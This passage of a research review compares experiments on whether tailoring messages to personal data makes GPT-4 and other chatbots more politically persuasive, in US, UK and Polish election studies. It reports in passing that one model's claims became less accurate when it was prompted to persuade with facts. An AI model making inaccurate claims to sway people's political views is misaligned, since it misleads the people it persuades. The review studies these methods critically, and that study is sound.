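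As in the debates, the extra information came with extra instructions. Only the model with the data was told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It also asked fewer questions (68% of its replies contained question marks, compared with 92% without the data), and a more assertive chatbot might be more persuasive regardless of the person's heart rate. In an earlier test by Wei and colleagues, judges rarely saw any adaptation to emotion when the model had the instructions but no data, which offers some reassurance. But those judges compared written replies and did not measure persuasion. To show that reading the person's state mattered, the researchers would need to keep the instructions and give the model somebody else's heart rate.

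## Experiments that found little or no gain from personalization

The studies in which ChatGPT matched messages to personality and the debates in which GPT-4 knew its opponent's demographics left open whether personalization makes AI more persuasive. Other experiments have directly compared personalized and unpersonalized AI persuasion on political questions, most of them with thousands of participants.

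### GPT-4 with true, false and no information

Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts collected GPT-4's messages for *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* in July 2023. The 8,587 participants, all US adults from Prolific, first reported their age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. GPT-4 then wrote each person an argument of about 200 words on digital privacy, sanctions on China, NATO or renewable energy.

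About 64% of participants read a message tailored to one, three, five, seven or nine of their own attributes. Another 16% read a generic message, 10% read one tailored to attributes they didn't have, and 10% read nothing. Everyone then answered five questions about the issue.

The generic messages were a strong comparison because GPT-4 was instructed in both prompts to act as a political persuasion expert and to choose arguments, tone and style for maximum effect. The tailored prompt also included the attributes and an instruction to use them without mentioning them.

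The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved people, compared with no message.

| Issue | True attributes | Generic | False attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, accurately tailored messages did somewhat worse than generic ones (P = 0.226) and somewhat better than falsely tailored ones (P = 0.152), but neither difference was significant. Generic messages did significantly better than falsely tailored ones (P = 0.016). Accurately tailored messages did significantly worse than generic ones on two issues, NATO (P of about 0.04) and sanctions on China (P < 0.001). No message increased support for the renewable energy position by much, perhaps because most people already held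 it.

The NATO results show a matching effect without a gain from personalization. Messages tailored to recipients' true attributes beat those tailored to false ones by 4.66 points, but the generic message beat both.

A P value of 0.226 means that a gap at least this large would appear in about 23% of such experiments even if tailored and generic messages were equally persuasive. It does not show that they are equally persuasive. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the averages and the P value, runs from tailored messages being nearly 4 points worse to their being about 1 point better. That is good evidence against a large average gain, but the experiment could easily have missed a gain of half a point, partly because the results varied so much between issues.

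Giving GPT-4 more information didn't clearly help either. Each extra attribute added an estimated 0.13 points (P = 0.20), and no attribute was significantly more useful than the others. People aged 46 and over responded more strongly to tailored messages than younger people, but Hackenburg and Margetts found no such difference by gender, education, party, political engagement or religion. With six comparisons, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one is significant by luck. The age result also compares older people with younger ones, so it doesn't establish that tailored messages were more persuasive than generic ones among older people.

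Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations for the overall result. The best argument for a policy may depend little on who reads it. GPT-4 may misrepresent what particular groups believe, as earlier research on language models suggested. Or it may capture a group's typical opinion but not the range of opinions within the group. Training on human feedback can push a model toward the most common view, so a Democrat might receive a message written for a stereotypical Democrat and find it off-putting.

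The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If the attributes were merely irrelevant, tailored messages should have done about as well as generic ones, unless using the attributes displaced better arguments. But tailored messages did worse than generic ones on China and NATO, which suggests that tailoring sometimes weakened the message.

### The exchange with Teeny and Matz

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who had both worked on the ChatGPT ad studies, responded with a letter titled *We need to understand "When" not "If" generative AI can enhance personalized persuasion*. According to Hackenburg and Margetts's *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they warned against treating the result as conclusive, arguing that GPT-4 had not tailored the messages enough and that "simple sociodemographics" were poor targets compared with "rich psychological characteristics".

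Hackenburg and Margetts agree that the tailoring was weak. Their participants barely noticed it. People who read an accurately tailored message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of a generic one to think their message would best persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. Hackenburg and Margetts also deny having concluded that personalization can't work. Their original paper said that a benefit might appear with better models or other methods.

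Hackenburg and Margetts reject the complaint about their use of demographics. Decades of political science research link party, race, age and gender to political attitudes, and campaigns have this information but rarely know a voter's personality. The researchers add that their study, unlike several of those cited against them, measured attitude change in a large randomized experiment.

Teeny and Matz are right that a null result for demographic tailoring is little evidence about personality tailoring. But their evidence doesn't show that psychological tailoring would have worked better in the political experiment. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* compared tailored and generic messages only for a trip to Rome and a pair of sneakers. A more direct test would repeat the political experiment with personality scores or moral values instead of demographics.

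In 2026 Teeny and Matz published *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, a framework for classifying such studies by the source and type of personal information, the complexity of the personalization and how the message reaches people. According to Kellogg Insight, the information might come from a survey, someone's online activity or their chats with an AI, and it might concern demographics, behavior or psychology. A message can draw on one trait or several, and it can be a fixed text or part of a conversation.

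Hackenburg and Margetts used up to nine survey answers about a person's demographics and politics to tailor a single written message. Teeny expects more precise information to work better. With less precise information, an advertiser might show an ad for a fantasy film to a science-fiction fan who can't stand dragons and elves.

The framework should help researchers find untried combinations, but none of its three design choices concerns what the tailored message is compared with.

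### Tailored messages and six-turn conversations

Lisa Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments in May 2024 for *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, one on immigration with 1,862 participants and the other on political and social views in the classroom with 1,819. Both samples roughly matched the US census on gender, age and race, and contained equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats.

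GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing opinion. Some people read a generic message, and others read one tailored to their background, including their religion, income, occupation, party and ideology. Two other groups had six-turn conversations with GPT-4. With one group it argued directly, and with the other it used motivational interviewing, a counseling technique that draws out people's own reasons to change. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

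Argyle and colleagues found that most of their treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no clear advantage for tailoring. They had predicted that the motivational interview would work best, followed by the direct argument, the tailored message and the generic message, but the motivational interview was often the weakest. No approach stood out among people who had started with the same opinion, either.

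Argyle and colleagues calculate that their experiments could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points. This is precise by the standards of the field, but tailoring would still have had to increase the persuasive effect by roughly 40% to 60% to be detected reliably. They accept that tailoring may produce smaller gains.

Tailoring may have done so little because GPT-4 apparently changed its presentation more than its arguments. The researchers compared the messages using software that places texts with similar meanings close together. The full tailored messages formed a separate cluster from the generic ones, but one-sentence summaries of the arguments in each group overlapped heavily.

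Argyle and colleagues consider this a strength of the design, because differences in the quality of the arguments can't explain the results. It also limits what the results can rule out. If personalization works by finding a different argument for each person, as Salvi and colleagues suggested for their debates, it had little chance to work here. Still, GPT-4 wrote these messages with the personal information and an instruction to tailor them.

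### A small gain across 707 issues

Detecting a gain of less than a point takes a much larger experiment. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the UK for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). Participants talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversations, which averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

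The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. In the simplest, they put the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it into the model's prompt.

Another method was fine-tuning, which means training a model further on selected examples. The examples were about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, and around half of them came with personal information. This included the person's initial rating and explanation, age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their opinion and how important they considered the issue.

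The third method used a reward model, a separate model trained to predict how persuasive a reply will be. The chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one. In about half of the conversations, the reward model could use the same personal information to choose.

This was better material for personalization than demographics alone, because someone's explanation of their opinion identifies the argument a model has to answer. But the information didn't include personality traits, so the experiments don't test the targets that Teeny and Matz prefer.

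Across all methods and experiments, personalization added 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Conversations without it moved people by 8.5 points, so the gain was about 5%. The interval excludes zero, so this is a small positive effect rather than a null result. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that personalization makes AI more persuasive but that other factors probably matter more.

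Hackenburg and colleagues reported the same estimates in their July 2025 preprint. They introduced the findings in its abstract with "Contrary to popular concerns", a phrase they cut from the later version.

The individual estimates ranged from −0.20 to 0.94 points. The next table shows the estimates for the second experiment's open models, which the researchers could retrain, and for the third's commercial models.

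| Models | Training for persuasion | Gain from personalization | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | None | 0.25 | −0.43 to 0.93 |
| Open | Fine-tuning | 0.02 | −0.81 to 0.85 |
| Open | Reward model | 0.89 | 0.02 to 1.77 |
| Open | Both | 0.94 | 0.06 to 1.81 |
| Commercial | None | 0.77 | 0.12 to 1.42 |
| Commercial | Reward model | 0.35 | −0.32 to 1.01 |

Personalization seemed to help the open models more with a reward model than without one, and the commercial models less, but the intervals overlap so much that both patterns could be chance. No estimate exceeds 1 point, but several of the intervals extend above that, so a particular method might help somewhat more than the average suggests.

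Other changes made a much bigger difference. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. That is more than five times the gain from personalization. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points of persuasion, so knowing about the person was worth roughly one or two more claims. (The claims weren't always true. For the most persuasive model, the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62% under the information prompt.)

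One prompt tailored the argument by telling the model to connect its position to the person's core moral values, and it did 0.78 points worse than the basic prompt. The 2024 ChatGPT studies found that matching messages to people's moral values had some effects on their ratings, but those studies relied on questionnaire scores that the models in the UK experiments didn't have.

Hackenburg and colleagues take the small gain as support for theories that people differ only a little in what persuades them. This is plausible, but the gain may also have been small because the models failed to find the message that works best on each person.

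### What a model learns during the conversation

An unpersonalized chatbot soon learns about the person from the conversation. Someone who opposes a new rail line because of the cost may well say so in their first reply, and the model can then talk about costs. The 0.43 points would therefore measure the added effect of having the information in advance, beyond what the model learns by talking. The total effect of adapting to the person could be larger. This is an inference from the design, since the experiments included no chatbot that ignored what people wrote.

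In the UK experiments, conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved people about 3 to 3.6 points more than a single 200-word message from the same model. Adapting to replies could explain part of that difference, but a conversation also has room for more arguments and facts.

In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, conversation had no clear advantage over a single message, even though GPT-4 had the person's background information in both kinds of conversation. The UK experiments also included a prompt for deep canvassing, in which the model draws out the person's views at length before arguing. This prompt did 1.53 points worse than the basic one. Any benefit from drawing out people's views evidently didn't make up for the drawbacks of the approach, which may include less time to argue.

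### Removing personalization in a Polish election experiment

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested what happened when they removed personalization from a chatbot. Before Poland's 2025 presidential election, their chatbots argued for either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. Some participants talked to the standard version, and others to a version without personalization, one that avoided facts, or one the researchers call non-specific.

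The standard chatbot arguing for Trzaskowski raised his existing supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 4.40 percentage points. Removing personalization reduced this effect by 5.20 points (interval 0.97 to 9.43, P = 0.016), which eliminated it. The standard chatbot arguing for Nawrocki didn't significantly change his supporters' stated likelihood of voting, and removing personalization made no significant difference.

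The result for Trzaskowski's supporters deserves some caution. The effect was also 5.98 points smaller with the non-specific chatbot and 3.55 points smaller without facts, although the second difference wasn't significant. All three comparisons use the same standard group, so an unusually high result in that group would make every other version look less effective.

Lin and colleagues also asked whom people would vote for if the election were held that day. The standard chatbots raised the share choosing Trzaskowski by 9.48 percentage points and the share choosing Nawrocki by 6.25. Neither effect differed significantly between versions. Both estimates have margins of error of 4 to 5 points, so the experiment could not have detected a gain as small as the one in the UK.
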